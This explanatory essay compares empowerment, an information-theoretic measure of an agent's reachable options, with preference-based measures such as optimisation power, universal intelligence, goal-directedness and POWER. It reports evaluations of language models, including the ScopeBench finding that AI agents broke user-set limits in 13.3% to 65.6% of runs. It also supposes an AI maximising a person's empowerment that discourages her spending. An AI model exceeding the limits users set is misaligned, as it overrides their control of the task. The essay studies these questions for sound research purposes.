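# Is Empowerment Enough? Measuring What an Agent Can Reach and What Reaching It Is Worth

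## What does empowerment measure?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent can affect what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a score that an animal or robot could use to judge which situations are good to be in, without anyone first having to specify what the animal or robot is for. An agent has high empowerment when its actions can lead to many futures it can tell apart, and none when its actions make no difference to anything it can detect. The score does not depend on whether any of those futures is pleasant, useful or wanted. Whether it can replace a score based on what the agent wants depends a good deal on the details of the definition.

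### A robot in a room of eight cells

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. One example is a robot in a room with two rows of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 along the top and 5 to 8 along the bottom. The state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next. Here, it is the number of the robot's cell. An action is something the agent can do in one time step. The robot has five actions: move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

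A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. "Always head right" is a policy, and so is "roll a five-sided die". The horizon is the number of future steps considered.

Designers usually specify a goal through reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. For example, a robot could receive a reward of 1 for every step that ends at a charger in cell 8 and 0 for every other step. A value function assigns each state the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. With a horizon of three steps, a robot that starts in cell 2 and drives straight to the charger arrives on the last step, so cell 2 has a value of 1 under that policy. The die-rolling robot reaches the charger in three of its 125 equally likely three-step sequences, so cell 2 has a value of 0.024 under its policy. These values change if the designer moves the charger.

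Calculating empowerment requires the states, the actions and the horizon, but no reward. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) point out in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) completely determine empowerment.

### Information through a channel

Claude Shannon developed information theory in the 1940s to deal with messages on noisy lines. Its starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a random quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

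$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the eight cells, the entropy of its position is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. If we already know where it is, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. If $X$ determines $Y$, that term is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

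A channel, in Shannon's sense, is a table of probabilities $p(y\mid x)$: how likely the receiver is to get $y$ when the sender sends $x$. How much information gets through depends on this table, but also on the sender's habits. A sender who transmits the same symbol every time conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes the habits from the picture by taking the best case over all of them:

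$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Capacity is therefore a property of the channel alone.

### The definition

The step that Klyubin and his co-authors took was to treat the agent's body and surroundings as the channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of $n$ actions, and the state that it observes $n$ steps later is the signal at the other end. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

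$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

One way to read the formula is as a guessing game. Somebody draws up a list of action sequences for the robot, with a probability for each, and the robot carries one out. An observer who knows the list sees only the cell where the robot stops, and tries to infer which sequence it followed. Empowerment is the most that the final cell could reveal, on average, under the best possible list. (The score also depends on which differences between states count; *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) writes that choice into the definition as a "sensor" that selects the relevant components.)

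This original version is open-loop, so the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not react to what it sees along the way. In 2011, Capdepuy extended the definition to closed-loop agents, which do react, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from that broader form. The open-loop form is easier to calculate with.

In a deterministic world, where each sequence has exactly one result, the calculation collapses into counting. Knowing the sequence leaves no doubt about the final state, so $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)$ is zero and the mutual information is simply $H(S_n)$. The entropy of a quantity with $N$ possible values cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, and it equals $\log_2 N$ when all the values are equally likely. The agent can always bring that about: it picks one sequence for each of the $N$ states it can reach and gives each of those sequences a probability of $1/N$.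 So

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N.$$

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result as a lemma. Salge, Glackin and Polani conclude in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that empowerment measures mobility or reachability in deterministic worlds.

From cell 2 the robot's 125 three-step sequences end in eight different cells, which is the whole room. Its three-step empowerment is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The horizon matters, and so does the starting place:

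| Horizon | From a corner (cell 1) | From a middle cell (cell 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 4 cells, 2 bits |
| 2 steps | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits |
| 3 steps | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 8 cells, 3 bits |
| 4 steps | 8 cells, 3 bits | 8 cells, 3 bits |

At four steps the difference between the corner and the middle has gone, because the robot can reach everything from either.

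With noise, empowerment is no longer simply the logarithm of the number of reachable cells. Suppose that after the robot's last move the floor jolts, and with probability $q$ the robot slides into the other cell of its column. All eight cells are still reachable, but the robot's action sequence no longer determines its final cell. Whatever the sequence, the remaining uncertainty is $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. The entropy of the final cell can still reach 3 bits, so the robot's three-step empowerment in cell 2 is $3 - H(q)$. For $q = 0.1$, this is $3 - 0.47 = 2.53$ bits, as much as a robot on a steady floor would have with about 5.8 cells to choose from. This is what Jung and his co-authors mean by "effective" when they informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states that the agent can bring about.

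When $q$ is one half, the row is pure chance and the robot controls only its column, which gives four distinguishable outcomes, or 2 bits. At $q = 1$, the robot always ends up in the row it did not aim for, yet its empowerment is back at the full 3 bits, because it can plan around an error that occurs every time. Noise lowers empowerment only to the extent that it makes the results of different actions hard to tell apart.

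### Why the definition takes a maximum

Empowerment maximises mutual information over the action probabilities because the simpler method, giving every action equal probability, can understate the agent's choice. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If every action is equally likely, the result is almost always the same, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats, barely more than if all 100 actions did the same thing. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms; 0.69 nats make one bit.) The maximisation gives the odd action a probability of one half and divides the other half among the remaining 99. The capacity is then $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, which reflects the agent's choice between two results.

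The gap is smaller in the room of eight cells. Of the 125 sequences from cell 2, 27 return the robot to cell 2 and three take it to cell 8, so choosing uniformly among the sequences gives 2.80 bits, compared with a capacity of 3 bits.

The gap can widen with the horizon, as a second example from Jung et al. shows. Their world has three states and two actions, and one state is a dead end that the agent can never leave. In one of the other states, the two actions have entirely different results, so at a horizon of one step both methods give an effective number of outcomes of 2. At five steps there are 32 action sequences, and a large share of them lead to the dead end. The effective number falls to 1.14 under uniform choice but stays at 2 at capacity, because the maximising distribution gives no weight to the surplus sequences that all end in the same place. In the dead end itself, the effective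 number is 1 at every horizon, so empowerment is zero.

Researchers generally calculate the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all sequences, repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ more from the average result, and ends when the estimate stops changing. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each state requires a separate optimisation. The number of sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon, so exact calculation is practical only for short horizons.

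### Influence the agent could have

The maximising distribution is a device for scoring a state, and it doesn't predict or recommend what the agent does. A robot that sits in cell 2 all day has the same 3 bits as one that tours the room, because the score depends on what the robot could do from there. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people, also uses the maximiser to score the state, not to model what the person will do.

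The distinction holds even when an agent tries to *maximise* its empowerment. Such an agent moves to the state within its reach that has the highest empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that it does not act out the distribution that achieves the capacity. With a horizon of two steps, such a robot would leave the corner for a middle cell, where it can reach seven cells instead of five. It would then have no reason to go anywhere else, so it might never use those options.

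### "All else being equal"

The 2005 work began with a problem with utility functions, the formulas that tell an artificial system which situations to prefer: designers have to invent and adjust one for every new task. Living things face a similar difficulty, since evolution gives feedback mostly through death, and populations are small compared with the number of possible behaviours. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, also from 2005, hypothesised that a single function might help individuals survive across species and circumstances, and so speed up evolution. The first candidates were too specific: the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, the money in a person's bank account. But each gives the individual more options. More sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more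 money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello had found a similar rule of thumb in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. If two positions are otherwise equal, the one with more mobility is better.

Empowerment generalises mobility to agents with noisy actions and limited senses. Its inventors claimed that it was universal and task-independent, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain both terms in *Empowerment*. The measure is *universal* because the same calculation works for any agent and world that one can describe with probabilities, even if the agent changes its body. It is *task-independent* because it uses no goal or external reward. They add that it is *local*, because the agent needs to know only what its own actions lead to over the horizon and doesn't need a model of the whole world. Their opening example is a corkscrew. Most people would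 say that it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they can judge this without simulating their lives with and without it. Salge and his co-authors call what such cases have in common preparedness.

In one of the first demonstrations, an agent on an open grid can move one cell per step or stay put. It can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment dips slightly near it, to 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive it, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent and box can end up in more combinations of positions. In a ten-by-ten maze, the cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be those with a short average distance to all other cells. The same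 paper suggests modelling a predator by giving all the agent's actions the same effect once it is dead. Its empowerment is then zero, so a drive to maximise empowerment includes a drive to stay alive.

The 2008 paper uses a standard problem from control engineering, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and it observes the pole's angle after ten pushes. Nobody tells it to keep the pole up. At each step it chooses the push that leads to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment, and this keeps the pole balanced. A pole that leans slightly while swinging back towards the vertical has up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the agent balances the pole because it cannot reach those leaning states by its own pushes.

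It is uncertain how much this implies about biology, as proponents of empowerment have acknowledged. Klyubin and colleagues thought organisms were unlikely to compute empowerment directly and proposed only that evolution might approximate it. In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that no work had yet provided a conclusive argument for the hypotheses behind the measure.

The practical claim was more modest than the word "universal" may suggest. The slogan of the 2005 papers is "everything else being equal, keep your options open", so the advice applies only when everything else is equal. In 2008 the same researchers gave a counterexample, in which somebody wants the pole to fall to the right and the upright position is therefore not the goal. They replied that an agent with the pole upright can easily let it fall to the right, whereas an agent whose pole has already fallen cannot get it back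 up. They claimed only that a state of high empowerment is a good first guess at where to wait when the agent does not yet know what its goal will be.

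## How do measures of capability differ from measures that use preferences?

The robot in the room of eight cells starts in cell 2, drives for three steps and stops in cell 3, without reaching the charger in cell 8. Perhaps it couldn't, because a wheel jams on that side of the room. Perhaps its battery is full and it has no use for a charger. It might also want the charger and be able to get there, but have put little effort into trying. An observer who sees only the final cell cannot tell which explanation is right.

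What an agent can do, what it wants and how far it uses its abilities to get what it wants are separate facts. A single piece of behaviour reflects all three, so telling them apart takes further observations. If the robot drives to cell 8 as soon as somebody repairs its wheel, it had been unable to get there, whereas if it goes only when its battery is low, it had not wanted to go before. In testing AI systems, *Instrumental Choices* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability, what models can do, from propensity, what they tend to choose.

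A capability measure, such as empowerment, scores what an agent could bring about, regardless of what it wants. Other measures have a preference component, meaning any part that ranks or weights outcomes, such as a reward, a utility function or a set of goals. POWER and individual power, two more recent measures, use many possible preferences at once. The preferences can come from someone other than the agent, and in several of the best-known measures the examiner supplies them.

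### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. Its power should therefore show in how small a target it hits. The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best and a way of measuring the size of a set of outcomes, which in a finite world can simply be counting. If $\Omega$ is the set of all outcomes and $x$ is the one that occurred, then

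$$\text{optimisation power}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in } \Omega}.$$

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits. Counting outcomes this way assumes they would all be equally likely without an optimiser. If they wouldn't be, the measure should weight each outcome by the probability it would have had without one.

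The ranking is essential. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. Each possible sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly this one would score 30 bits. But we could invent such a mind for any sequence. Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and the rest to test that guess. The guess is worth keeping only if it improves predictions by more than it adds in complexity.

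### Two scores for one room

Suppose the robot prefers higher-numbered cells, so cell 8 is the best outcome and cell 1 the worst. The table compares a robot that can reach the whole room in three steps with robots whose wheels have locked.

| Robot | Final cell | Empowerment | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach all eight cells | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Can reach all eight cells | 7 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
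| Can reach all eight cells | 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Stuck in cell 8 | 8 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Stuck in cell 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first three robots have the same empowerment because empowerment depends on where they could go, not on where they stop. An optimisation power of 3 bits means that the outcome was the best of eight by the robot's own ranking, but it doesn't show that the robot helped cause that outcome.

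The stuck robot in cell 8 shows this, and its score also depends on the baseline. If we treat all eight cells as equally likely without optimisation, it scores 3 bits. If we account for the locked wheels, which would leave it in cell 8 anyway, the outcome has a baseline probability of 1 and the score falls to zero. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to say that the coin *wants* to land heads, because saying that it always does predicts just as well.

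A deterministic robot's empowerment sets a minimum for the optimisation power it could achieve. A robot that can reach seven of the eight cells has 2.81 bits of empowerment, and however it ranks the cells, it can reach its first or second choice, which gives at least 2 bits of optimisation power. A robot that can reach only four has 2 bits of empowerment but is guaranteed only 0.68 bits of optimisation power, because its four favourites might be the four it can't reach.

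Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure confuses skill with circumstances. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another imagined a brilliant AI that has sensors and a power supply but cannot act on the world, and so would score nothing. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as the score in a single domain.

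### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had already proposed a formula for performance across domains. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is a world together with a reward signal, so each one comes with its own goal. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

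$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

$V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which is defined so that it never exceeds 1. $E$ contains every such environment that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it earns a little reward in almost every environment.

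Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argued that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is a good reason to include goals when we judge an agent by its performance. It is a weaker objection to empowerment, which does not depend on the agent's choices. But for the same reason, empowerment does not measure skill, so a clever controller and a stupid one with the same body and sensors get the same score.

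A universal intelligence score can't separate inability from unwillingness either. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random above only those that actively try to do badly. A brilliant agent that dislikes the examiner's rewards and works to avoid them would therefore rank below the random one.

The weights are a further difficulty. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language (formally, the reference machine), and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*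 (2025) supports their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this justification.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

One can also measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a goal, instead of scoring its results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

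Their first example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success that the mouse could have, the researchers construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, and so assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. They then pick the level that predicts the mouse best and compare the prediction with a coin toss:

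$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position perfectly predicts the mouse's movements. An agent scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the robot stuck in cell 8 shows no goal-directedness towards the charger, although simple counting gives its position 3 bits of optimisation power.

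The score depends on which variables the examiner chooses. If goals can be about the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because one can always say that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that the examiner chose the wrong variables. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further. It raises conceptual and technical objections to the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

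The score also doesn't resolve the original ambiguity. A mouse that scores 0.19 may be very hungry but have a poor sense of smell, or it may smell the cheese well but not want it much.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Tom Everitt, who had worked on the 2024 measure, tackled this ambiguity with a new team. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of an agent's usable ability that it actually uses:

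$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return from random actions}}{\text{return at full use of its abilities} - \text{return from random actions}}.$$

Suppose the task is to build a tower from the two tallest blocks in a set. On average, choosing blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skills would allow 17 cm, and the model actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

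Finding out what the model could have done is difficult, so the researchers split each task into subtasks and tested these separately. In the tower task, every measurement of a block contains random error, and the model may measure as often as it likes. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task by applying errors of that size to the blocks and picking the two that appeared tallest. The result is what they would expect from a model that measured as carefully in the full task as in the separate test. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, it also had to carry out its plan while the environment occasionally replaced its action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

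The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

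Goal-directedness also differed from performance. When the models had to plan and build two equal towers, none did it perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a given arrangement when that was the only task, yet did no better than the others on the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

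These models are now old, and all the tasks used blocks, so the study is more useful for its method than for its scores. The method assumes that a model does its best on the short subtasks, and it measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, a hastily built tower could result from that competing goal rather than from a lack of motivation.

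### Ability, tendency and belief

Several studies from 2026 separate ability from inclination in other ways. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the two different mathematical shapes. In the standard model of a test, more ability always means a higher chance of success. For a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they model success as

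$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the standard model of ability.

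In one of the researchers' examples, a system that likes red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger liking does. The system can compare the numbers in both cases. The researchers wrote deliberately easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Capabilities and propensities together predicted the behaviour of six families of language models better than either did alone.

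*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect limits users set. It has 30 tasks, each in versions with and without limits. The models' success rates ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the estimated share of runs in which they broke the limits ranged from 13.3% to 65.6%. The study concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily respect limits better, though it is a pilot and covers only web tasks.

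An agent can also fail because it is wrong about the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square on a grid. They trained a small classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many apparent mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. The classifier identified about 70% of the squares correctly, however, and the evidence is only correlational, since simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the moves.

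Another experiment in the same study points to inclination rather than capability. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When the door was gone and the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it could clearly reach the goal without it.

### Three jobs for a measure

Whether a measure needs a preference component may depend on its purpose. It may not need one when the purpose is to describe an agent. For example, an engineer who wants to record how much a jammed wheel restricts the robot can report the drop in the robot's empowerment without asking whether it had a preference for the cells it can no longer reach.

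A measure can also be used to predict what the agent will do. If we know only that the robot can reach eight cells, we can rule out everything beyond the room, but we have no reason to expect it in one cell more than another. Knowing what it wants, or at least what it usually does, would narrow the prediction.

A measure can also serve as an objective that a designer builds a system to increase. The objective does nothing to make the system protect what the measure leaves out, so an accurate measure may still be a bad one to maximise. Everitt and his colleagues suggest that developers could use their score either to monitor AI systems or as a training objective to make them more autonomous.

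## What goes wrong when the value of reachable states is ignored?

Giving a person more outcomes to choose from raises her empowerment, even if she would never choose them. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a hackathon paper on preserving human agency, gives an extreme example in which someone offers you a million new ways to make yourself suffer. They do you no good, because you don't intend to use them. But if you could already bring about 1,000 distinguishable outcomes, you can now bring about 1,001,000, and your empowerment has roughly doubled, from 9.97 bits to 19.93.

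Empowerment accounts for some harms. An agent that maximises it has a reason to avoid breaking a leg, because the injury would reduce the number of states it can reach, but it has no such reason to avoid pain that leaves its abilities intact.

The same paper has a milder example, in which someone gains the ability to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert. How much empowerment this adds depends heavily on the state description, which sets which differences in the world count as different states. Ten pebbles that can each lie in either of two hollows have 1,024 possible arrangements. An agent with time to move them all gains up to 10 bits of empowerment if the state includes where each pebble lies, and nothing if it includes only the number of pebbles. A designer can leave the arrangement out, but only by deciding that it doesn't matter, and other people, such as those who rake gravel gardens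 for a living, might disagree.

### A box in the wrong room

The hackathon paper's main example uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong place may stay there for good. In the example level, a human needs help to get a box out of a small space. A helper can push it up into a big room or sideways into a corridor, but the helper acts for only five steps, so it can't correct its choice later.

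The human could afterwards put the box on any of eight squares in the big room, but on only two or three in the corridor. A helper that maximises the number of options therefore chooses the room, which gives 3 bits instead of at most 1.58. But the targets are in the corridor and the human can't bring the box back, so she can no longer solve the puzzle.

The author played this level by hand and did not train an agent on it, so the example shows that the two aims can conflict but not how often they do. It also doesn't meet the condition that Klyubin and his co-authors put on their advice. They recommended keeping options open when the agent does not yet know its goal, but anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban can see what the targets are for, and the helper wouldn't need to know which one the human had in mind. The hackathon paper proposes replacing the count of options with a measure based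 on the goals that people might have.

### Keeping options and never using them

Suppose someone has a voucher for any one of eight meals. She can bring about nine outcomes in one step, by eating one of the eight meals or keeping the voucher, so her empowerment is 3.17 bits. Once she has eaten, she has nothing left to choose and her empowerment is zero. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest empowerment would therefore keep the voucher forever.

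If the agent needed the meal to survive and its horizon were long enough, it would eat, because starving would remove more options than the voucher provides. In general, such an agent spends what it has when this gives it more options later. It might buy food, tools or an education, but it has no reason to buy a concert ticket just to hear the music. An AI system that maximised a person's empowerment in this way might help her build up savings and then discourage her from spending them on anything she enjoys.

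Shortening the horizon would make the agent value distant options less, but wouldn't give it a reason to use the options it has. The voucher example already has a horizon of one step.

### Problems that preferences alone would not solve

Some objections to counting options have little to do with value. An agent may be able to reach a state in principle but be unable to aim at it. The hackathon paper gives the example of three stars that orbit each other and an agent with enough energy to nudge them. The system is chaotic, so tiny nudges can lead to many different futures, but the agent can't predict which nudge leads to which. If all of those futures count as reachable, someone could raise the count by making the world more chaotic.

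This is a good objection to counting states, but empowerment already discounts noise, as with the robot on the jolting floor. If the agent's nudges are imprecise, chaos amplifies the errors until the stars' positions carry almost no information about the intended nudge.

Capacity doesn't help with the paper's other example, a Rubik's cube. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, and each sequence of turns has exactly one result. With a long enough horizon, anyone who holds a cube has 65.2 bits of empowerment over it. This includes people who don't know how to solve it, because the maximisation covers every sequence of turns, even those they could never find.

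A preference component would not fix this by itself. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) discuss the same difficulty with their own measure, POWER, which is the best value an agent could obtain, averaged over many reward functions. There is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. Their remedy is to relax the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Describing the owner of the cube would likewise require a realistic model of what she knows how to do.

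Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment for looking at a single moment in the future. Suppose a courier visits one of two villages on every odd day and returns to her depot on every even day. From the depot, her empowerment is 1 bit at a horizon of one day, zero at two days, 1 bit at three days, and so on. It keeps alternating however long the horizon is, so her long-run empowerment is undefined. Empowerment alternates in the same way in one of the researchers' examples.

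Another of their examples concerns control over the path. Two buildings each have two rooms and two exits. In the first building, the left room leads only to the left exit and the right room only to the right exit. In the second, each room leads to both exits. In either building, a visitor can reach either room in one step and either exit in two, so her empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But if there is a coin in the left room and another at the right exit, only a visitor to the second building can collect both.

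Turner and his co-authors suggest solving this problem without preferences, by measuring the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. The first building has two trajectories, or 1 bit, and the second has four, or 2 bits. Turner and his co-authors still consider POWER better for this kind of model because its definition uses optimal value.

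### From attaining a goal to empowerment

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig use the whole trajectory in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a preprint dated 4 November 2026. They prove how empowerment relates to attainment, the probability that someone reaches a goal when she pursues it. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations, wrote the code and drafted the text under the direction of one of them, who then revised the prose. Other instances of Claude, and Google's Gemini, checked the mathematics. The human authors take full responsibility for the result. Their two main counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

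The paper's smallest example works like a drinks machine with two buttons. A customer wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses the button for the one she wants. She gets it nine times out of ten. Otherwise the machine jams, in the same way whichever button she pressed. Attainment is therefore 0.9 for both goals.

An observer who watches the machine can learn something about what she wanted. The researchers call this goal revelation, and define it as the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$:

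$$I(G;\xi) = H(G) - H(G\mid \xi).$$

Before she presses a button, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about her goal. With probability 0.9 a drink appears and removes that uncertainty, and with probability 0.1 the machine jams and the observer learns nothing. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9 bits. With $N$ equally likely goals, it can never exceed $\log_2 N$, no matter how complicated the world is.

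The main theorem puts goal revelation in a chain of four quantities:

$$\text{floor set by attainment} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{realised influence} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}.$$

To obtain the floor, imagine an observer who guesses that the customer wanted whatever she got. If she attains her goal 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain somebody can be who guesses right that often. If $\varepsilon$ is one minus the average attainment, and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$, then goal revelation is at least

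$$B = \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(N-1).$$

For the drinks machine, $N$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the floor is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If the agent is certain to reach every goal, the floor equals its maximum, $\log_2 N$. If the agent reaches its goals no more often than an observer would guess them correctly at random, the floor is set to zero.

In the preprint's general form, the floor rises with individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of the combined attainment of every goal in a goal family. The formula above is for the version that adds up the attainments. Raising each attainment to an exponent above 1 before adding can only lower the floor.

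Goal revelation is linked to realised influence because wishes affect the world only through actions. The machine responds to the button the customer presses, not to her thirst. Someone who already knew which buttons she had pressed and what had happened so far could not predict the next state any better by learning what she wanted. Anything the trajectory reveals about her goal must therefore come through her actions.

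Ordinary mutual information is a poor measure of what passes through them, because people also react to what they see. Someone who takes an umbrella on the day after rain produces a sequence of actions that carries plenty of information about the weather, although she has no influence on it. Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, leaves out this effect. It adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far tell us about the next state beyond what the earlier states already told us:

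$$I(A\to\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

If the weather is random from day to day, the umbrella adds nothing to this sum. Realised influence is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates. It equals goal revelation plus any influence that her goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of pressing buttons at random because she is bored. The second term is zero if her goal and what she sees fully determine her actions.

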